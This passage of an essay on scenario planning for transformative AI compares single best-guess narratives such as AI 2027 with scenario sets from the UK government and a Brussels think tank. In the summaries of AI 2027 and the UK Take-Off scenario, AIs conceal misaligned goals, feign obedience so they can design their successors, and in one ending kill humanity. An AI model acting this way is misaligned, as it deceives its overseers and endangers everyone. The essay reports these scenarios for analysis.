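# Scenario planning for transformative AI: testing a best-guess narrative with wargames and expert feedback

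## What scenarios, forecasts and wargames are

Scenario planning means describing how events could unfold, in enough detail that people can prepare for them. Governments, armies and companies have used it since the 1950s. Since about 2017, a small number of researchers have applied it, together with wargaming, to transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

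In one unusual branch of this work, forecasters write a single story with dated events, giving their best guess of how transformative AI will arrive, and test it with wargames and outside reviewers. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published online in April 2025.

Definitions of "transformative" AI vary in how much change they require. AI 2027 predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. *Intelligence Rising*, a description of a role-play game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, uses the term "radically transformative AI" for technology that brings practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life. That change must also be extreme enough to alter how people measure human progress, or to reverse trends that had looked permanent.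 These definitions depend on the technology's effect on society, not on how it works or how it scores on a test, so nobody can determine whether a new system qualifies by examining it in a laboratory.

### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast gives a probability for a stated event, such as "There is a 30 percent chance that an AI company will automate all of its coding before 2028." On 1 January 2028, people can check whether the event happened. If the forecaster has made many such forecasts, people can also check whether the events they gave a 30 percent chance happened about 30 percent of the time.

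A scenario is a description of how events could unfold. It may carry a probability, but most do not. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI governance, defines scenarios as combinations of parameters with particular values, often with a narrative attached. A parameter is a feature of the world that matters to the decision and could turn out in more than one way. In the simplest case, only one parameter varies. The economist Korinek, for example, varied the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and got three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. Several contrasting scenarios make up a scenario set. A best-guess narrative is a single detailed scenario, built from what its authors think most likely at each step.

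A plan sets out what an organisation intends to do. It can rest on a forecast, as when a company builds a refinery because it expects demand for oil to grow. The company can also test the plan by asking in which of several scenarios it would regret building the refinery.

Forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar events happened in the past, but Convergence Analysis points out that many of the largest questions about AI have no obvious class of similar events. For example, there is no base rate for humanity surviving the arrival of transformative AI. The group recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasting, partly because they help people find out which questions are worth forecasting.

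### Wargames

In a wargame, people play actors with conflicting aims, and their choices determine what happens. The Prussian army gave the method its modern form. Earlier German games had resembled chess, with pieces that moved from square to square. In 1824 Georg Heinrich Rudolf Johann von Reisswitz, a junior officer who had taken over the project from his father, showed the king and his generals a game played on accurate topographical maps. The king ordered a set for every regiment. Players wrote orders, as commanders in the field would, and an umpire moved the pieces according to how he thought real soldiers would interpret those orders. The umpire also rolled dice to determine losses and kept any unit the enemy could not see off the map.

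The purpose of these wargames was to let officers practise making decisions with poor information, against an opponent who was trying to beat them. But the rules were long, and few officers wanted to learn them. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the rules and letting an experienced umpire decide everything.

People who design games about AI still have to choose between those two styles. Someone has to decide what the players' moves lead to, which wargamers call adjudication, and can do so by rules, dice or judgement. In most AI games, the person who runs the session, called the facilitator, does this. The more a game relies on judgement, the more its outcome depends on what the facilitator believes about the world.

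Wargames have long covered more than troop movements. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) lists diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations among the later military subjects, and business, medicine and education among the civilian ones.

### Scenarios at RAND and Shell

Written scenarios grew out of a different military problem, planning for nuclear war. In the 1950s Herman Kahn was a strategist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US armed forces. No country had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so planners had no record to extrapolate from. Kahn wrote out how such a war might begin and continue, to make officials think through each step.

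Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Shell's French subsidiary knew Kahn's approach and wondered whether it would work for a company. Shell then based its plans on forecasts. From 1965, its Unified Planning Machinery covered six years, the first in detail and the next five more broadly. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are often right because the world often stays much the same, so managers come to rely on them. The forecasts then fail at turning points, when the most is at stake. He cited the summer of 1981, when the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 percent the following year. It shrank by 1.8 percent. Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte (2005) repeated the argument in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*.

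The first attempts disappointed Wack. In France, around 1970, his group picked two critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose value nobody knows. These were how much natural gas would be available and whether the French government would liberalise the oil market. Combining two values for each gave four scenarios, but the strategies they suggested to managers were obvious and contradicted one another. Soon afterwards, planners presented another four scenarios to Shell's top management. These covered a wide range of futures and were internally consistent, but they led to no decisions either.

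The work improved when the planners asked what each oil-producing country, consuming country and company wanted. Iran's reserves would begin to shrink after about five years, so Iran would have good reason to push for higher prices and perhaps to pump less. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground. Wargamers reason in a similar way, although Wack's team did so without anyone playing the roles.

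In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, and the three versions differed in how the world responded. In the B family, the supply remained sufficient. The planners wrote the B family mainly to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. One version, which they nicknamed "three miracles", required very large discoveries in every oil province at once, producers happy to drain their reserves for their customers' benefit, and a world that never needed spare capacity.

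The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, well before the date in the scenarios. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had acted on the insights of the 1972 set. He was an insider describing a celebrated success, but he was frank about this failure, and it changed his aim. Afterwards he cared more about changing how managers saw the world than about producing a document that would look good in hindsight.

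Shell's planners had a best guess about the future, but they presented it within a set of several scenarios, none of which was the official prediction. Managers could then compare it with the futures they would have preferred. A 2013 article in the Harvard Business Review draws the usual lesson that scenario planning in Shell's style was never really about predicting the future. However, Wack calls the A family of scenarios the most likely outcome, and by 1973 his team regarded a disruption as certain. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption arrived 5 or 15 years late, only to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

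### The first AI role-plays and stories

In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), visited the Future of Humanity Institute, then part of the University of Oxford, and took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI. CSER says it "did not end well". Avin began to run such games himself, and one series of these became Intelligence Rising. By 2020 he and his colleagues had held more than 30 events, with between three and 70 participants each.

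The early games had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles, such as a head of government or the chief executive of a technology company, and could attempt anything. Each turn covered one or two years. The facilitator decided the results of the players' actions, sometimes with a random number generator, and then described the new state of the world. In one game, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, a public that was mostly content because of a universal basic income, and reports of a newly developed AGI. The sources of those reports were between 25 and 75 percent confident that it was safe.

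Avin and colleagues had a reason for choosing this method. They took from the older literature a list of conditions under which role-play is worth the trouble:

- the outcome depends on decisions by several parties that affect one another;
- nobody knows the full range of options;
- large organisations may have to work together;
- big changes are likely;
- the parties are in conflict.

AI development arguably meets all five. They argued that a lone expert has trouble following how so many decisions interact, while a group of players with opposing aims works some of this out by playing. They wanted the games to train people and explore possible futures, and did not offer any single session as a prediction.

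The written branch began at about the same time, with a different aim. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to write the most realistic history of the coming years that he could. He wrote it for a workshop on "vignettes", short concrete stories about the future. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on top of it, and so on. He observed that most writers choose an ending first and then invent the events that lead to it, whereas real events happen in order and aren't arranged to make a point. He also thought that discussion of AI had become too abstract, and that trying to write a concrete example would show the writer which possibilities were less plausible than they had seemed.

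In the story, chatbots of 2022 are fun to talk to but erratic. Hype peaks in 2023 and fades in 2024, while the United States and China fight over chips. In 2025 AIs learn to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, at the level of human experts, and in 2026 the same technology makes AI assistants useful for serious work. Kokotajlo admitted that he had to make up much of the story and that at several points he wrote something implausible because he could think of nothing better. He fully expected events to diverge from it quickly, and he challenged anyone who held that against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

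Kokotajlo posted the piece on 6 August 2021. He intended to continue the story until it reached extinction, utopia or something equally final, but he stopped at 2026. In a later introduction, which a user named Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says that he "chickened out". The piece still became his most popular post. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists some misses, but Alexander had by then joined work on the sequel, so he was not a neutral judge.

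### AI 2027

That sequel is AI 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote it in a livelier style. By then Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and left. Lifland has a strong record in forecasting competitions, Larsen had done AI safety research, and Dean was finishing degrees in computer science at Harvard.

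The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks. OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals, builds enormous datacentres and trains its AIs mainly to speed up AI research. China pools its own effort around a company called DeepCent and in February 2027 steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. In March 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does the coding work of the best human engineers at an AI company, faster and more cheaply. Agent-3 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve about four times as fast as they would without AI help. By September its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and makes them improve about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend,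 and it plans to build the next model to serve those goals. OpenBrain's safety team finds worrying but circumstantial evidence of this, which a whistleblower leaks to the press in October. With DeepCent two months behind, the company and senior officials must choose whether to continue, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending they continue, the AI persuades people to deploy it everywhere, and once it has enough robots it kills humanity with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending the government merges the leading American projects, outside researchers help to build an AI whose reasoning people can read, and the resulting superintelligence obeys a small committee of executives and officials. The committee mostly uses its power well and strikes a deal with China's AI, which is misaligned but weaker.

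AI 2027 has one branch point, a moment after which the story continues in more than one way. Its two endings share every event up to the autumn of 2027, so they are not a scenario set in Shell's sense. For example, an AI company automates its coding in early 2027 in both versions, so a reader who doubts this will happen has no alternative to consider.

The AI Futures Project also says it aims for predictive accuracy, which Wack had given up. AI 2027 is therefore a scenario partly meant as a forecast, and this has caused some confusion. Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their modal year (the single most likely one) at publication, and that their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds of AGI) were somewhat later. The two can differ because even the most likely single year may have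 a low probability.

The writers drew on about 25 wargames, which they called tabletop exercises, and on comments from more than 100 people before publishing the scenario. Someone who plays the Chinese leadership has a reason to look for moves the writers overlooked, and someone who knows how chips are made can correct a production figure. But a corrected story is still one of very many possible paths, and it comes true only if every step does. The players and reviewers may also share the writers' assumptions, in which case their agreement adds little support for the story. The question is which weaknesses of a single story wargames and reviewers can fix.

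## Choosing between one detailed narrative and a set of scenarios

A team describing the arrival of transformative AI has to decide early how many futures to write. In the same time, it can work out one story in detail or several in outline. The UK government and a Brussels think tank both chose several and published their methods, so readers can see how each team decided which futures to keep.

### The UK government's five scenarios

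The UK's Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), described five ways AI could develop by 2030. Its staff built them from six critical uncertainties:

- capability: how fast AI improves, and at which tasks it matches or exceeds people;
- distribution and model access: how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can use the best models;
- security: whether AI stays under human control, and how well malicious actors exploit it;
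- adoption: how widely people use AI, and how much autonomy they give it;
- labour displacement: whether AI mostly replaces workers or mostly helps them;
- global cooperation: how far countries work together on AI, and whether competition over it makes conflict worse.

Each uncertainty was scored from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 5 represent plausible extremes for 2030, so even a world that scores 1 for capability has much better AI than existed in 2026.

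Scenario planners have to choose which possible worlds to describe, because six factors produce too many to cover. If each factor could take only three values (low, medium and high), there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations. With five values each, there would be 15,625. If all 729 were written up and each took ten minutes to read, an official would spend about 120 hours, or three working weeks, reading them before testing any policy.

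The office developed its method for choosing scenarios in 2023, when it wrote an earlier set for that November's AI Safety Summit. It took the two extremes of each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Staff checked every extreme against every other and dropped the inconsistent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. Likelihood was not a criterion, so a likely future could lose to an unlikely one from which officials would learn more. For the 2026 edition, the office kept this framework but rewrote all the stories and made labour displacement, previously part of adoption, a separate uncertainty.

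In two of the new scenarios, AI progress slows. In Slow Burn, organisations give AI little autonomy and defences against misuse mostly hold. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly catch up with proprietary ones, which benefits everyone, including criminals. In another two, progress continues until AI can do most of what a remote worker does. The economy booms in Augmented Growth, where employers still keep people involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy they don't, and large numbers of office workers lose their jobs. The last scenario, Take-Off, resembles AI 2027 with later dates. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at almost all intellectual work, China is close behind the United States, developers neglect safety, and the AIs have goals that they conceal.

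The scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do in response. An official with a proposal for retraining workers, for example, can ask how it would fare in Transformation Economy. If that world already included a successful retraining scheme, its unemployment would be lower, and the official could not tell what the proposal added. In its first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the office conceded that it was unrealistic to expect the government to do nothing until 2030. If UK policies succeed in dealing with the problems the scenarios describe, the real future should turn out better than they suggest. The first set also contained no mostly favourable world, because most of the experts the office consulted thought a good outcome would require government action. The office added Augmented Growth in 2026 to balance the risks with more of the opportunities.

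The scenarios can also overlap. The office expects the real future to combine elements of all five, or to pass from one into another. In Slow Burn, for instance, progress slows after 2028 partly because existing designs reach their limits. Developers then look for new designs, and the office warns that a sudden breakthrough could catch institutions unprepared. A country could therefore live through Slow Burn until 2030 and something like Take-Off a few years later. This overlap makes it hard to assign probabilities to the scenarios, since the probabilities don't have to add up to 100 percent. The office put likelihoods outside the scope of its work.

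### The Centre for Future Generations' method

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used a more systematic version of the same method, which foresight researchers call morphological analysis. Analysts list the possible values of each factor, rule out inconsistent combinations, and build scenarios from the rest.

Analysts can save a lot of work by judging pairs of values instead of whole worlds. With six factors of three values each, there are 135 pairs to judge, compared with 729 worlds. If two values cannot occur together, analysts can rule out all 81 worlds that contain both.

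The Centre's team started with 25 factors and kept nine. They dropped factors that mainly affect other factors, such as a global economic crisis, and factors that mainly result from others, such as job losses. They then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question:

- Can AI agents reliably do ordinary office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
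- Do the safeguards on leading models prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to make AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work?
- Is the United States less than a year ahead of China?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can anyone download a very powerful model?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to beat each other?
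- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models?

Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team removed those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, but some of these reasons are stronger than others.

They ruled out as inconsistent any scenario in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone while the United States is less than a year ahead of China, unless there is an international agreement. Those two answers do conflict if the leading developer is American. But the rule also excludes scenarios in which a Chinese company has a year's lead, which fit both answers if read literally.

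The team thought it implausible that the two governments would launch huge rival projects before AI could speed up AI research. This judgement removes 128 of the 512 combinations. But a government might well start such a project earlier because it expected AI to automate the research.

The team also left out worlds in which powerful downloadable models circulate without large-scale misuse. They did this because they thought policymakers would learn more from the cases with misuse and because they wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because they thought such worlds unlikely. The share of scenarios that end well therefore doesn't indicate how likely a good ending is.

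Next, the team sorted what remained into groups. If changing one answer didn't alter what a policymaker would need to do, they merged the two worlds. They aimed for no more than ten stories to avoid overwhelming readers, and after expert feedback they settled on the set published in *The future of AI*: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each of these five scenarios has two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced AI.

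Each scenario is a small branching narrative. In Plateau, the leading company bets on one last enormous training run in early 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards.

### What a scenario set leaves out

Morphological analysis makes the elimination orderly, but people still choose the factors beforehand and judge the combinations. For instance, the Centre dropped job losses because it treated them as a consequence of other factors, while the British office made them one of its six uncertainties. Although both teams used the same method and wrote about roughly the same years, their scenarios prepare officials for somewhat different problems.

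A set of scenarios can also miss a plausible world. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its 2026 scenarios generally assume more capable AI will lead to wider use. Law, cost or distrust could instead keep organisations from using very capable AI. The office's first set included a world like this, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use.

The main benefit of a set is that planners can look for conclusions that hold in every scenario. The Government Office for Science found a few in its first set. For example, the UK would be better off in all five worlds if more people knew how to use AI safely and effectively. The Centre for Future Generations drew a broader conclusion, that society changes significantly in every scenario it examined, and announced it in a press release titled *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*.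 This is a reasonable view, but the Centre also chose the scenarios, and it might have reached a different conclusion if it had included a world where AI stalls and companies lose interest.

Planners face a harder choice when a policy helps in only one scenario. Suppose a programme costs £1 billion and would save £10 billion in Take-Off but nothing in the other four. It is worth buying only if Take-Off is more than 10 percent likely. The Centre considered giving likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously. That is a fair reason, but officials still have to set a budget, so they will guess the probabilities themselves, usually with less knowledge than the Centre has.

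### The case for a single narrative

Someone writing a single detailed narrative must keep deciding what happens next. In a grid of scenarios, a planner can put "yes" beside "binding international agreement", but the narrative's writer also has to decide who proposed the agreement, why the other side accepted it and how each side would catch the other cheating.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes drafting the scenario that followed AI 2027. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. When they reached that point in the story, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and much of that technology didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it. They also changed their view of which policies were most urgent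 in the real world.

Writers of scenario sets can get some of this benefit, and the Centre for Future Generations wrote its stories year by year. But a team with ten endings to finish has less time to work out the consequences of each. It also usually leaves out the details that would reveal inconsistencies, such as how many chips a country has in a particular month.

A single narrative also makes predictions for specific dates, which can turn out to be wrong. In AI 2027, the leading company earns $35 billion in 2026 and by early that year is improving its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. People can compare those numbers with what real companies report. The AI Futures Project wanted its predictions to be tested this way, and said that concrete predictions, along with public disagreement from others, would make it possible to judge years later who had been right. The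 British scenarios also contain dates, such as a fall in the markets in 2028, but none is presented as the expected one, so a rise in the markets that year wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

Finally, a single story can attract more readers than a set of scenarios. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, by its authors' count. The Croatian news site tportal reports in *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* that US Vice President J.D. Vance said he had read the scenario and was worried. The Government Office for Science says that departments across the British government have used its first set of scenarios, but those readers are mostly officials at work, and few people would read five government scenarios for pleasure.

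### The case against a single narrative

A detailed narrative covers only one path. If events diverge from it early, a planner who prepared for its later stages may have wasted the effort.

Readers also can't tell which parts the authors are confident about, because every event in a story seems equally certain. The AI Futures Project points out that it would be awkward to interrupt the plot to say that an event has a 38 percent probability. Readers can't easily tell which details the rest of the story depends on either, so they may spend their time arguing about the ones that don't matter.

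In AI 2027, for example, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027. In an expandable box beside the story, the AI Futures Project explains that this was roughly its median guess, but that the change could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster, so a year of the plot could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The story proceeds month by month, and readers who don't open the box won't see this range.

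While the team was working on *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that they kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because it "would be annoying to change".

Journalists also took the year literally. About nine months after publication, the team complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the magazine Inc had implied that the authors were once confident of a milestone such as AGI in 2027. But when AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers had also compared the old most likely year with a newer median, which exaggerated the authors' change of mind. The team admitted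 that it hadn't displayed its original medians very prominently. Newspapers have room for only one date, so the footnotes, expandable boxes and long supplements that AI 2027 included to prevent this misreading mainly helped careful readers.

Writers who spend months on one story may also mislead themselves into thinking it more likely than it is, because it is so easy to picture. The AI Futures Project calls anchoring too much on one scenario "perhaps the biggest risk" of writing one, and says it wants to write many, with different starting conditions and branch points.

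Writing five narratives as detailed as *AI 2027* would take a long time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, occupied most of the team's time for a year, according to Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026). The Centre for Future Generations took about eight months to go from starting construction of its scenarios to finishing ten endings. The comparison is rough because the teams differ in size and the stories in length, but it suggests why few groups will ever write five such detailed narratives.

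### Which form suits which purpose

The better choice depends on what the team wants its readers to do.

| Purpose | Form that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring what could happen | Scenario set | The authors vary the main factors deliberately, so readers consider futures they would not have thought of |
| Forecasting | One narrative, with probabilities published beside it | People can check the dates and numbers, and the probabilities show how sure the authors were |
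| Testing a plan | One narrative of the plan, then a set | Writing the plan out reveals missing steps, and the set shows whether it works in more than one future |
| Persuading | One narrative | More people read it and remember it, though they may also accept its assumptions without noticing them |

A forecast that states only the probability of AGI by 2030 gives a planner no idea of what the preceding months would look like. A detailed narrative describes those months but can't express how much sooner or later AGI might arrive. A set of scenarios could serve as a forecast if the scenarios were mutually exclusive and each had a probability. The British and Brussels sets meet neither condition because the teams had other purposes.

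Testing a plan takes both a detailed narrative and a set of scenarios because a plan can fail in two ways. It may lack a necessary step, as the agreement between the United States and China did before the writers added verification, or it may work only in the future that the planners had in mind. A single story is good for finding missing steps, but a plan that succeeds in its author's favourite story has passed a fairly easy test. AI 2040 combines the two approaches to a small extent. It presents a recommendation rather than a best guess, and contrasts its preferred plan with four alternatives. But those alternatives are other responses that the United States could choose, so they do not cover the full range of ways in which the technology might develop.

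A single narrative works best, and needs the most caution, when it is used to persuade. In 2026 a group of investors, AI researchers and think-tank staff published Europe 2031, a five-year story in which Europe fails to secure its place in AI and becomes poor and politically irrelevant. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike reports that within weeks, people at closed-door meetings on the subject had gone from asking how Europe could achieve sovereignty to saying that it needed access to the best American models at any cost. This is one critic's impression of private meetings, so it is weak evidence of how far opinion moved.

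Europe 2031 depends on a chain of assumptions about AI, economics and geopolitics. It describes in vivid detail what happens if Europe ignores these assumptions and they prove true, but not what happens if Europe spends billions acting on them and they prove false. A set of scenarios could have included both outcomes.

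## Writing the best-guess narrative

Lifland wrote the first draft of what became AI 2027 in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and the team published the final version more than a year later. Kokotajlo's 2021 story took much less work. In *daniel kokotaljo*, he gave Sun a rough guess of two months at half-time.

### Writing forwards, then starting again

The team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021. They began with the period up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again, as the AI Futures Project explains on the scenario's website.

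A second pass helps because writing the end of a story shows writers what matters near the beginning. If a model's theft turns out to be important in 2027, for example, they need to go back and work out how well the company guarded its models in 2026.

The team says it wasn't trying to reach any particular ending, and writing forwards makes it harder to steer towards one. But a writer can't simply choose the most likely event each time, as Lifland explained to Filan (2026) in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Suppose that every month there is a 3 percent chance of something very strange happening. The most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing strange happens, so a writer who always picks it will never include a strange event. Yet the chance of at least one over the 30 months from July 2025 to December 2027 is about 60 percent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably has too few such events.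 Any particular strange event is very unlikely, though, so including one makes the story easy to criticize.

The team therefore tried to choose the most likely answers only for the big questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how involved the government would get. They filled in the rest with details they knew were individually unlikely.

The team finished the "race" ending first. They then returned to the branch point, where a committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to slow down, and asked what would most likely leave humans in control from there.

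The second ending is a best guess in a weaker sense, because the writers had settled the outcome in advance. It requires a different vote, and it also requires OpenBrain to switch successfully to a safer way of building AI, with only a few months to check that it works. Lifland told Filan that the people in this ending are lucky. The team wrote it partly to show which decisions mattered, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain of disaster than they were.

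### Asking whether each actor follows its incentives

When several continuations seem possible, writers can test each one by asking whether every actor's behavior makes sense given what that actor wants and knows. Shell's planners asked this about Iran and Saudi Arabia. AI 2027 often explains its characters' moves the same way.

In February 2027, for instance, OpenBrain shows its new model, Agent-2, to the US government, even though a company might prefer to keep such an advantage secret. Hiding the model would be riskier than showing it, because the executive branch is almost the only body that can stop OpenBrain and might find out about the model anyway.

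In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence faces a hard choice about when to steal a model. It can probably do so only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. If it takes Agent-1 immediately, it uses its one chance on a weaker model. If it waits, OpenBrain's security may become good enough to prevent the theft. In the story, it waits and steals Agent-2.

The misaligned Agent-4 does not try to escape from its datacentre. Designing the next model is worth more to it than escaping, and OpenBrain will let it do that as long as it seems obedient.

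This test is most useful when it stops the writers from writing the story they would like. Before settling on the second ending, they spent some time trying to write a better one, in which people slow AI down for much longer than two or three months and don't need luck to make it safe. They couldn't find a realistic route to it, because governments would have had to behave in ways the writers didn't find believable. Lifland considers this a useful result in itself, but it is only one small team's failure, and others might find a plausible route.

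An actor's incentives rule out some moves but usually leave more than one. When the President learns about Agent-2, he could nationalise OpenBrain or leave it alone, and either would fit his interests. In the story, he listens to advisers from the technology industry and leaves it alone. The writers also decide what each actor wants, so if they misunderstand the Chinese leadership, they will misjudge its moves without noticing.

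### The five supplements

The team published five research papers alongside the story to justify its main assumptions.

- **Compute.** Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, started from chip production and companies' spending, and estimated how much computing power the leading AI company would have. The writers used his figures for the size of OpenBrain's training runs and the number of AI copies it can run.
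- **Timelines.** Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, started from trends in benchmark results and estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder. In the story, this happens in March 2027.
- **Takeoff.** Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, started from that superhuman coder and estimated how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. The writers used this to space out the milestones of 2027.
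- **AI goals.** Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, started from how companies train their models and listed the goals that an AI might end up with. The writers picked one for Agent-4.
- **Security.** This supplement traces how well AI companies protect their models' weights and their algorithmic secrets over time. According to AI 2027's *Research* page, it explains why the team expects thefts of both. In the story, China not only takes Agent-2 but also keeps a spy inside OpenBrain until August 2027.

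Only some of the supplements came before the story. Dean did much of his work early, and the writers copied his numbers in. Changing them later was easy, because a somewhat larger or smaller datacentre didn't alter the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the superhuman coder to 2028 would have meant rewriting much of the story. Lifland told Filan that these forecasts served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The story's dates originally came from Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. He has said that the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible. Because the model was a check on a date the team had already chosen, the two aren't separate pieces of evidence.

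Some of the compute forecast also depends on the story. Dean says his estimates of how many chips exist and who uses them are largely independent of AI 2027. But his estimates of the leading company's revenue and power use, and of how many AI researchers it runs, mostly assume that AI improves as fast as it does in the story.

The goals forecast shows how much uncertainty one plot decision can hide. Kokotajlo considers six possibilities for what an AI might end up pursuing. It might follow its written rules, what its developers intended, or a distorted version of either. It might instead seek whatever its training rewarded, things that tended to go along with reward, such as knowledge and power, or something else. The writers chose knowledge and influence for Agent-4, because an AI that finds such things useful in training might come to want them for their own sake. Lifland remembers the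 team giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

### From chips to a superhuman coder

Dean measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2024. He estimates that the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027. Chips get about 1.35 times more efficient each year, and factories make about 1.65 times more of them, so total computing power grows roughly 2.2 times a year. He also expects the leading company's share of the total to grow about fourfold. With the total growing tenfold, that company would have about 40 times as much computing power.

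More chips let a company train larger models and run more experiments. In the timelines forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic account for this effect only indirectly, by extending a trend from years in which companies kept adding chips. The trend is in "time horizon", a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In March 2025 the best public model had an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

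They then had to estimate how long the horizon must be before an AI counts as a superhuman coder. Their definition requires that the company can use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and that each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Lifland guessed that this requires a horizon of 10 years on tasks like METR's, while Jurkovic guessed six weeks.

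To grow from 15 minutes to ten years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, the horizon would have to increase 80,000-fold, or double just over 16 times. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, this would take about 73 months, until spring 2031. But Lifland and Jurkovic gave 45 and 40 percent chances, respectively, that the trend would speed up, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last. In that case it would take about 37 months, until spring 2028. Reaching Jurkovic's six weeks would take only about 10 doublings, until late 2028 at the steady pace or summer 2027 if the trend speeds up.

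The reason to expect an increase is that someone who can manage a 100-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a 500-year one, whereas someone moving from one-minute to five-minute tasks has to learn a great deal. This is an intuition about people, and Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that it may not apply to AI.

Their model also allows for the time needed to make the coder fast and cheap, for companies having better models than they release, and for AI speeding up the research along the way. With these included, both got a median of 2027. A second method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which they expected AI to match the best humans in about 2026. It then adds time for what the tasks leave out, such as working in huge codebases without clear instructions, which gave Lifland a median of 2028.

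After considering what neither method covers, such as politics and the economy, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's 2028. Three professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch arrived at 2033. The story's date of March 2027 is earlier than all of these, although everyone thought 2027 one of the most likely years. By that month, AIs in the story can do tasks that take a skilled person years. Even if "years" means only two, the horizon has to double 14 times in 24 months, or about once every seven weeks. (Lifland lengthened the model's forecasts in May 2025, after outside criticism.)

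### The AI R&D progress multiplier

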